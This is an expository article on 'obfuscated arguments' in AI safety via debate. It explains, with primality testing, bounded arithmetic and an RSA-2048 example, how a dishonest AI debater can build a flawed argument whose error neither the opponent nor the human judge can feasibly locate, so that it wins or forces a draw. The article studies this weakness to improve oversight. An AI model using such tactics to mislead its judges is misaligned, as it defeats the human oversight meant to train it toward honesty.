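# Arguments whose errors are hidden by computational hardness

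## Knowing that an argument is wrong without finding the error

An obfuscated argument is one that both sides of a dispute know is flawed, although neither can feasibly find the flaw. The term comes from AI safety research, where such arguments are an obstacle to a proposed method for supervising AI systems, but the concept belongs to mathematics and computer science. A short calculation can prove that an argument contains an error even when every known way of finding the error would take astronomically long. Researchers have built such arguments from the factors of large numbers, from hash functions (which turn an input of any length into a short code), from chains of ordinary logical steps, and from proofs too long for anyone to write out.

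It is possible to know that an error exists without finding it, even when no cryptography is involved. Suppose a clerk copies a million payments from paper vouchers into a ledger. The office already has a checksum for the vouchers, a single number computed from all the amounts, in this case their sum. An auditor adds up the ledger and gets a different number. Unless the auditor has added wrongly, at least one line of the ledger is wrong, but no line looks suspicious. If the clerk made exactly one mistake, any given line has a 999,999 in 1,000,000 chance of being right, so the auditor could sensibly bet that each line is right while being certain that one of the bets will lose.

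Searching a ledger for a bad line is tedious but feasible. The auditor compares each line with the vouchers, so a ledger twice as long takes twice as long to search. If the office also has the correct sum for each half, each quarter and so on, the auditor can repeatedly choose a half that disagrees and reach a bad line after about 20 comparisons. The cryptographic and logical constructions allow neither method. A problem that takes n binary digits to state may have 2^n "lines", so each extra digit doubles the search, and nobody knows a feasible way to compute the subtotals. With n = 200, a machine that checked a billion billion lines a second would need more than 10^34 years to check them all.

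### Debate before a weaker judge

Whether anyone can find the error in an argument became a practical question with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to check. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. When the answers differ, the honest debater is the one arguing for the true answer, and the other is the dishonest debater. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

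A debater defends a large claim by splitting it into subclaims that together should imply it, then splitting those again until the subclaims are small enough for the judge to check directly. The whole argument is a tree with these smallest subclaims as its leaves, and it may be far too big to show to anyone. The debate follows a single path through the tree, because at each level the opponent picks one subclaim to attack and the debate doesn't examine the rest. Irving and colleagues argued that one such path, chosen by strong opponents, is evidence about the entire tree, much as an amateur can guess which of two professional Go players is better by watching one game.

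One of their examples works like the ledger with subtotals. A debater states how many prime numbers there are below 2^n, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one of the halves is false too. The opponent names that half, the debater has to split it again, and after n rounds they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge can therefore settle a question about 2^n numbers with some addition and subtraction and one primality test. Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with perfect play and a judge of modest speed, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time.

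Irving and colleagues' theorem sets no limit on the debaters' computing power. The opponent has to know the true count to name the false half, and the best algorithm they cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps to compute it, a 31-digit number when n = 200. They called the complexity results analogies and expected no practical system to reach all of PSPACE. Five years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) observed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theory still left open whether limits on computing power might favour the dishonest side.

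In another example from the 2018 paper, two debaters dispute a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never seen. The critic starts by naming the lemma and the page where the first mistake occurs, and the debate then narrows to a single inference that the judge can follow. A critic who knows that the proof is wrong but cannot say where the mistake is cannot start this process.

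### What makes an argument obfuscated

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on trials of debate with human debaters and human judges. They had repaired several weaknesses in the rules, but one was left over: a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They defined such arguments partly by what the debaters know. Both know that the conclusion is wrong, and in addition:

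- a small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid;
- the argument is so large that no naive way of going through it is likely to turn up a flaw;
- neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can reply only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Arguments of this sort are conjunctive, so they fail if any step fails. The main question can be easy, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the manoeuvre as splitting such a question into hard subclaims. Its remedy is to ask the critic for probabilities instead of the error's location.

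A judge can't reject every argument of this description because, as Barnes and Christiano point out, some honest arguments fit it too. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is right, but the argument is also large and conjunctive, a few flaws would ruin it, and nobody could find those flaws by searching at random. The dishonest debater can claim that it has flaws without being able to say where. The clerk can likewise tell the auditor that one of the checksum's million additions went wrong and that nobody can tell which. A judge with time to check a hundred lines and a hundred additions will probably find them all correct, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one. Barnes told Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, that both debaters can claim to know of a flaw in the other's argument that is intractable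 to find.

The honest debater's only remaining option is to persuade the judge that the opponent's failure to produce a flaw is informative. Barnes and Christiano therefore also require that this persuasion fail. It may fail because the opponent could not have found a flaw, or because the honest debater does not know whether the opponent could have. It may also fail because the honest debater knows this only from long experience with similar problems, which there is no good way to convey in a debate.

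The ledger example does not meet this requirement. The clerk could redo the million additions in an afternoon with a calculator program, and if no mistake turned up, the judge would have excellent grounds for believing the auditor. For a similar reason, Barnes and Christiano doubted that their own cryptographic example, an argument that a large composite number has no factors, would defeat a real debate. So for a dishonest debater to succeed, the error must be hard to find, and the soundness of the honest argument must be just as hard to demonstrate.

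When both halves are present, the dishonest side can undermine training without winning. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that, under the classic rules, it can use an obfuscated argument to force a draw. Barnes considered a draw as worrying as a loss for the honest side. The judge's verdicts are supposed to train the AI systems to be honest, and repeated draws do not train them towards any particular behaviour.

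### What random checks can find

Suppose an obfuscated argument has N leaves and exactly one is false. If the judge checks k different leaves chosen at random, the probability of finding the false one is k/N. An argument that splits every claim in two and goes 20 levels deep has 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves, so 100 checks find the flaw about once in 10,500 tries. A judge who initially thought "no false leaf" and "one false leaf" were equally likely, and who then saw 100 correct leaves, should lower the probability of a flaw from 50% to 49.998%.

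A debater who knew where the error was could lead the judge to it with 20 choices, one at each level. Debate improves on random checking only when a debater has this knowledge, and nobody knows where the error is in an obfuscated argument.

Random checks work far better on arguments that can survive a few errors. If a conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the leaves are false, 100 random checks of a false conclusion miss every false leaf about once in 38,000 tries. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. A debater lists two thirds of the papers as supporting the claim. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly listed. That is a quarter of the listed papers, so each random check of one has at least a one in four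 chance of finding an error. This protection depends on a wide margin. If the debater lists only 50 papers out of 99, a single wrong one overturns the majority, and the opponent has to check all 50.

Choosing the checks cleverly does not solve the judge's problem either. Li and colleagues prove a limit that holds for any strategy, even one that adapts to earlier results, sees the whole tree and has an honest debater's help. The limit applies to trees in which every claim needs all of its subclaims and each of the N leaves has a different question. For any sound argument on such a tree and any strategy that makes m checks, there is a flawed version of the argument that the strategy accepts at a rate within m/N of the rate for the sound one. A judge who wants to be right nine times out of ten about both versions therefore needs at least 0.8N checks, or about 839,000 of the 1,048,576 leaves.

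Barnes and Christiano concluded from the same difficulty that, under the rules they had, a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search or robust enough to tolerate errors. A judge who can check that many steps hardly needs a debate, because both sides can write out their arguments in full and a program can go through them.

The limit that Li and colleagues prove applies when the judge's verdicts are a black box, meaning that the only way to learn whether a leaf is true is to ask the judge. The leaves of a mathematical argument have structure, and someone may find a shortcut that exploits it. An error in such an argument stays hidden only if no feasible shortcut exists, and whether one exists is a question for complexity theory.

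### What makes the search hard, and for whom

Finding the flaw in an argument with a false conclusion is a total search problem, meaning that a solution always exists and is easy to check but may be hard to find. If every leaf were true and every step followed from the steps it cites, the conclusion would be true, so a false conclusion guarantees that there is a false leaf or a bad step. Finding the error in the ledger is also a total search problem, though an easy one. The guarantee that an error exists can come from a fact about the whole, such as a sum that does not match, and that fact need not show where the error is.

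Hard examples usually start from a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. If x is chosen at random, no feasible method can find x, or any other input with the same output, from f(x) alone, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. The random choice matters because many problems have only a few very hard cases, and a dishonest debater needs hard cases on demand.

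Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers rely on hardness assumptions, which are unproved but widely held beliefs that no feasible algorithm solves a given problem. The evidence for them is mostly that many attempts to find such algorithms have failed, and a later attempt could succeed. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that deciding whether a list of constraints can all hold at once, when each involves only three yes-or-no unknowns, takes exponential time in the worst case. As Popular AI (2026) noted in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the result does not show that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It also does not rule out one-way functions. Earlier that month, The Information's *OpenAI’s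 Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* had described concern among leading cryptographers after OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. Any claim that the flaw in an obfuscated argument is infeasible to find also depends on a hardness assumption, so it would fail if someone found a fast enough algorithm.

The search also has to be infeasible for both debaters. Debate is designed to handle flaws that only the judge cannot find, since the honest debater can find them and point them out. If the liar is so much stronger that only the honest debater is unable to find the flaw, debate fails for a simpler reason, which is that the debaters are unequal. Irving and colleagues guarded against this by training copies of the same network against each other. Copies have the same blind spots, so neither can find a flaw that the other misses. Li and colleagues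 locate the obfuscation problem in this setting, where the debaters have equal but limited power.

A debate between equally strong debaters can still be unfair, because the two sides face different tasks. Li and colleagues note that identifying the flawed subproblem may take far more computation than creating the subproblems did. The dishonest debater has to pose a hard problem but doesn't have to solve it. Giving the honest debater more computing power helps little. Where exhaustive search is the best known method, a thousand times more computing power lets the honest debater solve problems about ten binary digits longer, and the dishonest debater can choose one that is eleven digits longer.

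## Proving a number composite without finding a factor

The dishonest debater can create a hard problem of this kind by multiplying two large primes. The debater announces the product, claims that it is prime, and supports the claim with an argument that covers every possible factor. To know that this argument is flawed, the honest debater has to know that the number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. Finding such a factor would prove this but is infeasible for a large product. The honest debater can instead run a primality test, an algorithm that decides whether a number is prime, usually without finding a factor.

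### Fermat's little theorem

Most primality tests build on a theorem that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640. If p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For example, 2^6 = 64 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. So a single number a, called the base, proves that n is composite if n does not divide a and a^(n−1) leaves a remainder other than 1 when divided by n.

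For n = 8051 and base 2, the test uses only the remainder of 2^8050 on division by 8051. Repeated squaring gives this remainder quickly, even though 2^8050 has 2,424 digits. In binary, 8050 is 1111101110010. The method starts with 2 for the leading digit. For each later digit, it squares the current remainder, doubles the result if the digit is 1, and keeps only the remainder on division by 8051.

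| Power of 2 | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2² × 2 = 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8² × 2 = 128 | 128 |
| 15 | 128² × 2 = 32,768 | 564 |
| 31 | 564² × 2 = 636,192 | 163 |
| 62 | 163² = 26,569 | 2416 |
| 125 | 2416² × 2 = 11,674,112 | 162 |
| 251 | 162² × 2 = 52,488 | 4182 |
| 503 | 4182² × 2 = 34,978,248 | 4704 |
| 1006 | 4704² = 22,127,616 | 3468 |
| 2012 | 3468² = 12,027,024 | 6881 |
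| 4025 | 6881² × 2 = 94,696,322 | 460 |
| 8050 | 460² = 211,600 | 2274 |

The last remainder is 2274, not 1, so 8051 is composite. The calculation took 12 squarings and 8 doublings. A number with 2,048 binary digits needs at most 2,047 of each, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second.

None of these remainders is a factor of 8051 that the honest debater could point to. The obvious number to check for a shared factor is 2273, which is 2274 − 1. If 2^8050 left remainder 1 when divided by one of 8051's prime factors, that prime would also divide 2273, and Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor (gcd) would find it. But gcd(2273, 8051) = 1.

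A proof of Fermat's theorem explains why the factor stays hidden. If n is odd, multiplying each of the numbers 1, 2, ..., n−1 by 2 and taking remainders on division by n gives the same numbers in a different order, so 2^(n−1) × (n−1)! and (n−1)! leave the same remainder. If n is also prime, none of the terms in (n−1)! shares a factor with n, so (n−1)! can be cancelled from both sides, and 2^(n−1) leaves remainder 1. For 8051 that conclusion is false, so the cancellation must be invalid. At least one of the 8,050 terms must therefore share a factor with 8051, but the proof doesn't identify which.

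Like the auditor's checksum, the remainder 2274 therefore proves that there is a bad term but doesn't show which one it is. In this small case, the bad terms are the 178 multiples of 83 or 97, the prime factors of 8051, and trial division by the first 23 primes finds one. When n is the product of two primes with 1,024 binary digits each, fewer than one term in 10^307 is bad.

### The Miller–Rabin test

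Fermat's test misses some composite numbers. For example, 3^90 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 91, even though 91 = 7 × 13. A Carmichael number is composite but passes the test for every base that shares no factor with it. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

Gary Miller and Michael Rabin closed this gap with another property of primes. If x² leaves remainder 1 on division by a prime p, then p divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1). It therefore divides one of these factors, so x leaves remainder 1 or p − 1. A number x that breaks this rule for n is called an unexpected square root of 1, and it proves that n is composite.

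The test for an odd number n starts by writing n − 1 as 2^s × d, with d odd, and choosing a random base a. It then computes the remainder of a^d modulo n and squares it s − 1 times modulo n, which gives a list of s remainders. If n is prime, the list starts with 1 or contains n − 1. If neither holds, n is composite. For n = 8051 and base 2, the list has only one entry, 460, because 8050 = 2 × 4025. Since 460 is neither 1 nor 8050, 8051 is composite, and the test ends one squaring earlier than Fermat's.

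An odd composite number n passes the test for at most a quarter of the possible bases, so it passes k rounds with independently chosen bases with probability at most 1/4^k. For 20 rounds, that is less than one in a trillion. Only the verdict "prime" is uncertain. If n fails for some base, that base proves n is composite, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The honest debater, who argues that n is composite, can therefore be certain of it.

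In a special case the test also reveals a factor. For 91 and base 2, Fermat's calculation ends with remainder 64, and one more squaring gives 4096 = 45 × 91 + 1, which leaves remainder 1. So 91 divides 64² − 1 = 63 × 65 but divides neither 63 nor 65, and it must therefore share a factor with each. These factors are gcd(63, 91) = 7 and gcd(65, 91) = 13. Base 3, for which 91 passes Fermat's test, gives the factors without the extra squaring, since 3^45 leaves remainder 27, 27² leaves remainder 1, and gcd(27 − 1, 91) = 13.

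Fermat's calculation gives 1 for every base that has no common factor with a Carmichael number. If the number fails the Miller–Rabin test for such a base, the test has therefore always found a square root of 1 other than ±1, modulo the number, and that root yields a factor.

The dishonest debater's numbers are rarely this convenient. For a product of two primes p and q, the special case depends on the common factors of p − 1 and q − 1. For 91 = 7 × 13, these are 6 and 12, which share the factor 6. For 8051 = 83 × 97, they are 82 and 96, which share only the factor 2, and further squaring never turns 2274 into 1. Large primes chosen at random are nearly always like 83 and 97 in this respect.

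### Tests without random choices

In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the first primality test that uses no randomness, relies on no unproved hypothesis and always runs in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. The AKS test, named after their initials, is based on the fact that an integer n > 1 is prime exactly when n divides every coefficient of (X + 1)^n except the first and last. For example, 5 divides all the middle coefficients of (X + 1)^5 = X^5 + 5X^4 + 10X^3 + 10X^2 + 5X + 1, but (X + 1)^4 has a middle coefficient of 6, which 4 does not divide.

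Checking every coefficient is hopeless for large n, since there are n + 1 of them. AKS replaces X^r by 1 for a fairly small number r, which adds together all coefficients that lie r places apart and leaves only r totals to compare. Jalali and Ježil (2026), in *Feasibility of Primality in Bounded Arithmetic*, set out the algorithm as follows, with logarithms to base 2:

1. If n is a square, a cube or a higher power of a whole number, output "composite".
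2. Find the smallest r for which none of the powers n, n², n³, ... up to exponent (log n)² leaves remainder 1 on division by r, and which has no factor in common with n.
3. If some number up to r has a common divisor with n that lies strictly between 1 and n, output "composite".
4. If n is no larger than r, output "prime".
5. For each a up to a limit of roughly √r × log n, compare (X + a)^n with X^n + a, using the r totals and keeping only remainders on division by n. If they ever differ, output "composite".
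6. Otherwise output "prime".

A suitable r of at most about (log n)^5 always exists, which keeps the running time polynomial. Steps 1 and 3 give a factor whenever they output "composite". For a number as small as 8051, r has to exceed 168, so step 3 finds 83. A product of two very large primes reaches step 5. If the comparison there fails for a = 1, one of the r totals is wrong, but that total combines about n/r coefficients and does not show which middle coefficient is not divisible by n. The position of any such coefficient shares a factor with n, so finding one would amount to factoring n.

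The correctness proof has to show that every prime passes and every composite number fails. Primes pass because of the fact about coefficients. For the other direction, suppose for contradiction that a composite n passes, and let p be one of its prime factors. The comparisons in step 5 then extend from the polynomials X + a to all their products, which give a family of different remainders. One count gives a lower bound on the size of this family, and another, based on the number of roots a polynomial can have, gives an upper bound that is smaller than the lower bound, which is a contradiction. The proof uses the existence of p but gives no method for computing it.

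Miller's original test was also deterministic, but it depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how the primes are distributed. PrimePages' *Miller's test* explains that, under this hypothesis, a number n that passes for every base below 2(log n)², with natural logarithms, is prime. For a number with 2,048 binary digits, that means about four million bases. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own machine checks and those of others passed. Miller's test therefore no longer depends on an unproved hypothesis. It still does not produce factors on demand, and according to Key Material's *The Riemann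 hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), the proof changes nothing for cryptography.

### Why a simpler proof would give the factors

All these tests prove that a factor exists without computing it. Perhaps they don't find one only because mathematicians have not yet found a more elementary proof that AKS is correct, which would also show how to find a factor. Bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic that studies deliberately weak theories of the whole numbers, makes this idea precise.

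The relevant theory is S^1_2, which Samuel Buss introduced in 1985. It contains the usual rules for addition and multiplication but restricts induction. To prove by induction that every number has some property, one shows that 0 has it and that x has it whenever half of x, rounded down, does. The property must have the form "there is a y, within a stated bound, that passes a certain polynomial-time check".

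Buss's witnessing theorem says that if S^1_2 proves that for every x there is a y that passes such a check, then a polynomial-time algorithm can compute such a y from x. Roughly, the proof supplies a y for 0 and a method for turning a y for half of x into a y for x, and the algorithm applies this method once for each binary digit of x. With ordinary induction, from x to x + 1, it would have to apply the method x times. Fleming, Grosser and colleagues (2026) recall in *Provable Reductions in TFNP* that proofs with ordinary induction on properties of the same form yield only local searches, which move from one candidate to a better one and may take exponentially many steps.

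Now suppose that S^1_2 proves the correctness of AKS. A fast factoring algorithm follows:

1. The correctness of AKS includes the claim that if n is prime, AKS outputs "prime".
2. A number n greater than 1 is prime when no y between 1 and n divides it. So the claim can be rewritten: for every n greater than 1, either AKS outputs "prime" or there is a y between 1 and n that divides n.
3. Both parts of this are quick to check for a given n and y, by running AKS and by dividing n by y.
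4. The witnessing theorem therefore gives a polynomial-time algorithm f that computes a factor of n whenever AKS outputs "composite".
5. AKS outputs "composite" for every composite number, so f finds a factor of every composite number.
6. To factor n completely, split it into f(n) and n/f(n), run AKS on both parts and split again whichever is composite. A number with k binary digits needs fewer than k splits, so the total time is still polynomial.

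Step 5 relies on the claim that composite numbers fail the test. That claim must be true, but it does not matter which theory proves it. The algorithm comes entirely from the proof that primes pass. The honest debater also relies on the claim that primes pass to conclude from the output "composite" that a factor exists.

The same reasoning applies to Fermat's little theorem. If S^1_2 proved it, there would be a fast algorithm that takes a number and a base for which the number fails Fermat's test, and returns a factor. Given 8051 and 2, it would return 83 or 97. Combined with the Miller–Rabin test, which finds either such a base or an unexpected square root of 1, this algorithm would again make factoring easy.

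### Which theories are strong enough

The standard proof that primes pass AKS multiplies out (X + a)^p, which has p + 1 terms, exponentially many in the number of digits of p. Jalali and Ježil point out that it is unclear how to carry out this step with polynomial-time reasoning. They assume its conclusion as an axiom, the generalized Fermat's little theorem (GFLT), which covers exactly the comparisons in step 5 of the test. They then prove AKS correct in S^1_2 with GFLT and two further axioms:

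- the injective weak pigeonhole principle, by which no polynomial-time function sends 2m different numbers to 2m different numbers below m;
- a root bound, by which one can number the roots of a polynomial of degree d over a finite field using only the labels 1 to d.

The two further axioms are used to prove that composite numbers fail. S^1_2 with GFLT is enough to prove that primes pass, but this does not help with factoring. GFLT amounts to assuming that whenever a comparison fails, the number has a factor. An algorithm extracted from a proof that uses this axiom would need to be given the factor each time the axiom came up. Jalali and Ježil accordingly report that the extraction seems to give only trivial reductions for factoring.

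They also prove that a single stronger theory, VTC^0_2, implies everything about AKS that these axioms do. VTC^0_2 can count the members of exponentially large sets, so it can handle the full expansion of (X + a)^p. The theory T_2^count, which adds counting functions to induction over bounded properties, is also strong enough. Without the counting functions, it becomes T_2, which is probably too weak, because over T_2 even Fermat's little theorem implies a case of the pigeonhole principle that nobody has proved in T_2. It is not known whether T_2 could prove AKS correct if the pigeonhole principle were added as an axiom.

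The 2026 papers differ on how strong VTC^0_2 is. Fleming and colleagues call it incomparable with Buss's full hierarchy of theories, meaning that neither contains the other. Jalali and Ježil define VTC^0_2 to include all of T_2, which is equivalent to that whole hierarchy. The papers probably differ because the theory has two kinds of objects, numbers and sets of numbers, and a set can also represent the binary digits of a far longer number. Jalali and Ježil treat the number being tested as an ordinary number, for which all the axioms of T_2 hold, and use sets for the exponentially long expansions. Fleming and colleagues describe VTC^0_2 as reasoning with a class of shallow circuits that can count, which fits what can be proved in it about sets. If Buss's theories are also taken to be about sets, neither they nor VTC^0_2 appears to contain the other. The containment does hold for the AKS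 theorem as Jalali and Ježil prove it, so the theory that suffices for their proof has the full strength of Buss's hierarchy plus the ability to count.

This gives an upper limit on the reasoning required, and the factoring argument gives a lower limit if factoring is hard. The gap between S^1_2 and VTC^0_2 is wide, and a proof may well be found in some intermediate theory. Fleming and colleagues knew of no other polynomial-time algorithm in the literature whose correctness S^1_2 cannot prove in this sense, though they construct further examples from the search for errors in formal proofs.

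### How secure the assumption is

Several results from late 2026 lowered the proven upper bounds on factoring time, though not to polynomial time. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) proved that a deterministic algorithm can find the smallest prime factor of N in fewer steps than any fixed power of N, once N is large enough. The previous bound was about N^(1/5). A month later, Google's Cogentic system produced a deterministic algorithm whose running time is exponential in roughly the cube root of the number of digits, according to *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026). The best proven bound since 1992 had been exponential in roughly the square root.

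On 30 November, in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, Recht (2026) dismissed rumours that someone had broken RSA, the encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring. He counted factoring among the problems with no known efficient algorithm, but gave as a reason for unease that either answer to the question "Does N have a prime factor below k?" has a short proof. A prime factor below k proves "yes", and the full list of prime factors proves "no". Problems with this property tend to be easy, and Recht could name only three for which nobody has an efficient algorithm. A fast factoring algorithm would therefore be less surprising than a proof that P equals NP.

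If factoring is hard, neither the AKS theorem nor Fermat's little theorem can be proved in S^1_2. This limit applies to the general theorems. Any particular composite number can be proved composite very simply by stating a factor, but the honest debater doesn't have one. The honest debater has a remainder such as 2274, which anyone can recompute, and a theorem showing that this remainder implies a factor exists. Under the same assumption, no efficient general method can find a factor from these.

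## An argument that a composite number has no factors

RSA-2048 is a number with 2,048 binary digits, or 617 decimal digits. It belongs to a series of challenge numbers that the company RSA Security began publishing in 1991. Each is the product of two large primes that the company kept secret. Everyone can therefore be sure that RSA-2048 is composite, but neither side in a debate knows its factors. Barnes and Christiano used it in their cryptographic example. If the dishonest debater had created the number by multiplying its factors, the example would fit their definition less well, because that debater would know where the argument was false.

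The question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater answers yes, because a primality test reports that the number is composite. They defend the test by proving that some lemma L is true and that L implies the test is always right when it reports a composite number. If the test is Fermat's, L is Fermat's little theorem, and the argument also includes the record of the test, which is at most 4,094 squarings and doublings.

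The dishonest debater answers no, picks a number X and makes two claims:

- the lower claim: RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X;
- the upper claim: RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

Together these claims leave only X itself as a possible factor, and a single division rules it out. In Barnes and Christiano's account, the honest debater can only reply that at least one of the claims must be wrong, because the primality test is right, but that they can't tell which. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof, that either the lemma or the step from the lemma to the test must be wrong. For the manoeuvre to work, X has to be chosen so that both debaters find the two claims about equally likely. Otherwise the honest debater would attack the less likely claim and usually be right.

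### Making exactly one claim false

In this wording both claims can be false, and the honest debater can always name a false one. Let the number be N = pq, where p and q are its prime factors and p < q. Then p < √N < q. If X ≤ √N, then q is greater than X and the upper claim is false. If X > √N, then p is less than X and the lower claim is false. Anyone can compute √N, so the honest debater knows which claim to attack. The difficulty starts only at the next level, when the dishonest debater splits the attacked claim again.

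Limiting the argument to factors no larger than √N removes this weakness. Every composite number has a factor from 2 to its square root, because two factors that both exceeded the square root would multiply to more than the number, so the dishonest debater only has to argue that N has no factor in this range. When N is the product of two different primes, the range contains exactly one factor, p. If the lower claim covers 2 to X and the upper claim covers X + 1 to √N, exactly one of them is false. For a number with more than two prime factors, the same is true if both claims are about the smallest factor greater than 1.

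The number 8051 = 83 × 97 is small enough to show the whole path. Its square root is about 89.7, so the dishonest debater has to defend the range from 2 to 89, which contains 88 numbers. Halving it, and always following the false claim, gives seven splits:

| Disputed range | Lower claim: no factor in | Upper claim: no factor in | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–89 | 2–45 | 46–89 | upper |
| 46–89 | 46–67 | 68–89 | upper |
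| 68–89 | 68–78 | 79–89 | upper |
| 79–89 | 79–84 | 85–89 | lower |
| 79–84 | 79–81 | 82–84 | upper |
| 82–84 | 82–83 | 84 | lower |
| 82–83 | 82 | 83 | upper |

The last false claim is that 83 does not divide 8051, and the judge can refute it with one division.

The full tree has 88 leaves, one for each candidate, and 175 claims in all. Eight of them are false: the original claim and one at each of the seven levels below it. Every split is sound, because a range with no factor in either half has no factor at all, so the reasoning that joins the claims contains no error. Anyone who knows that 83 is a factor can easily fill in the last column of the table. The honest debater got only the remainder 2274 from Fermat's test, which doesn't help fill in any row.

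A dishonest debater can sometimes do better than halving the range by size. Suppose both sides know that the two factors of 8051 have seven binary digits each, so both lie between 64 and 127. The honest debater then knows that the smaller factor is in the upper half of the first split. A careful dishonest debater would instead put X near the middle of the remaining candidates, 64 to 89. This is why Barnes and Christiano define X by what the debaters believe rather than by its position in the range.

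RSA-2048 is about 2.5 × 10^616, so the tree has about as many leaves as its square root, 1.6 × 10^308. Halving reaches one of them after at most 1,024 splits. Background knowledge shrinks the tree too little to matter. RSA keys normally use two primes of equal length. If both factors have 1,024 binary digits, the smaller one lies between 1.40 × 10^308 and 1.59 × 10^308, which excludes 88% of the leaves and cuts about three splits. About one in 710 numbers of this size is prime, so skipping the composite candidates as well reduces the tree to about 2.6 × 10^304 leaves.

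### Answering the interval questions would factor the number

Barnes and Christiano remark that an honest debater who reliably knew which claim to attack could factor RSA-2048. The proof begins by supposing that some method can tell, for any interval, whether N has a factor in it.

1. Start with the interval from 2 to √N, which contains p and no other factor.
2. Ask whether the lower half contains a factor. If it does, keep the lower half, and otherwise keep the upper half.
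3. Repeat until one number is left. That number is p, and dividing N by it gives q.

Each answer halves the interval, and √N is less than 2^1024, so 1,024 yes-or-no answers are enough. For 8051 the answers would be no, no, no, yes, no, yes, no, which lead to 83.

Conversely, anyone who knows p can answer every interval question below √N by comparing p with the two ends of the interval. Factoring N and answering the interval questions are therefore equally hard, except that finding p takes about a thousand interval questions. If factoring RSA-2048 is infeasible, the honest debater has no feasible way to find the right path down the tree.

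Some of the interval questions are easy. A primality test settles the question for the full range, and a few divisions settle it for any interval that contains only a few numbers. The hard questions are about intervals of intermediate size, and the debate has to pass through those to get from the top of the tree to a leaf.

Even a debater who picked the false claim only 99% of the time, with independent errors at each level, would reach the right leaf about once in 29,500 attempts. The debater could check each attempt with a division, and so could factor RSA-2048 in an afternoon. About 512 correct choices would be enough, rather than all 1,024, because Don Coppersmith proved in 1996 that a fast algorithm can recover p from roughly the first half of its binary digits. So if factoring is hard, the honest debater will go wrong somewhere in the upper half of the tree.

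Rousseau's factoring algorithm of October 2026 works in much the same way. It counts the divisors of N that begin with given binary digits, which means counting the divisors in particular intervals. These counts serve the same purpose as the subtotals in the auditor's ledger. Rousseau's proven bound contains constants of unstated size, so it does not give a running time for RSA-2048.

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the work on doubly-efficient debate, the dishonest debater divides the whole range up to N into many intervals at once, instead of two, and claims that none of them contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false, those for the intervals containing p and q, and the opponent has no better method than checking every interval. Even with a thousand equal intervals, each would contain more than 10^613 numbers.

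A commenter on that post attributes the problem to the wide gap between having nothing and having a prime factor. In many tasks, partial effort is useful. For example, someone looking for a good travel route finds a better one by searching longer, and a judge can compare the two routes. By contrast, a debater who has ruled out 10^20 candidate factors of RSA-2048 has nothing to show the judge, and had a negligible chance of finding a factor among them.

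This method does not work for the opposite lie, that a prime number is composite. "N has no factor" is a conjunctive claim that needs every candidate to fail, whereas "N has a factor" needs only one to succeed. A debater who defends the second claim by splitting must say at each level which half contains the factor, and after at most 1,024 answers is committed to a single number that does not divide N. The debater can't spread the error thinly over the tree, because the opponent can let the splitting run to its end.

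### The two arguments as the judge sees them

Every step of the honest argument is correct. In the dishonest argument, only the leaf that contains p and the claims on the path to it are false. A judge who tests a million leaves at random has about a 6 in 10^303 chance of finding the false leaf.

| | Honest argument | Dishonest argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | N is composite | N has no factors |
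| Calculations to check for 8051 | 20 | 88 |
| Calculations to check for RSA-2048 | at most 4,094 | about 1.6 × 10^308 |
| False steps at the bottom | none | one |
| Opponent's reply | some step is wrong, but I don't know which | the same |

A judge who sees only a few steps, as under the debate rules Barnes and Christiano were testing, cannot see the rows that differ.

The middle rows are also why they did not expect the example to cause problems in a real debate. A reader of their post asked why the judge could not simply verify every step of the honest argument. For RSA-2048 the judge can, because an ordinary computer repeats the 4,094 calculations in well under a second and a proof of Fermat's little theorem fits on a page. Doubling the number of digits in N doubles the number of calculations in the honest argument but squares the number of leaves in the dishonest one.

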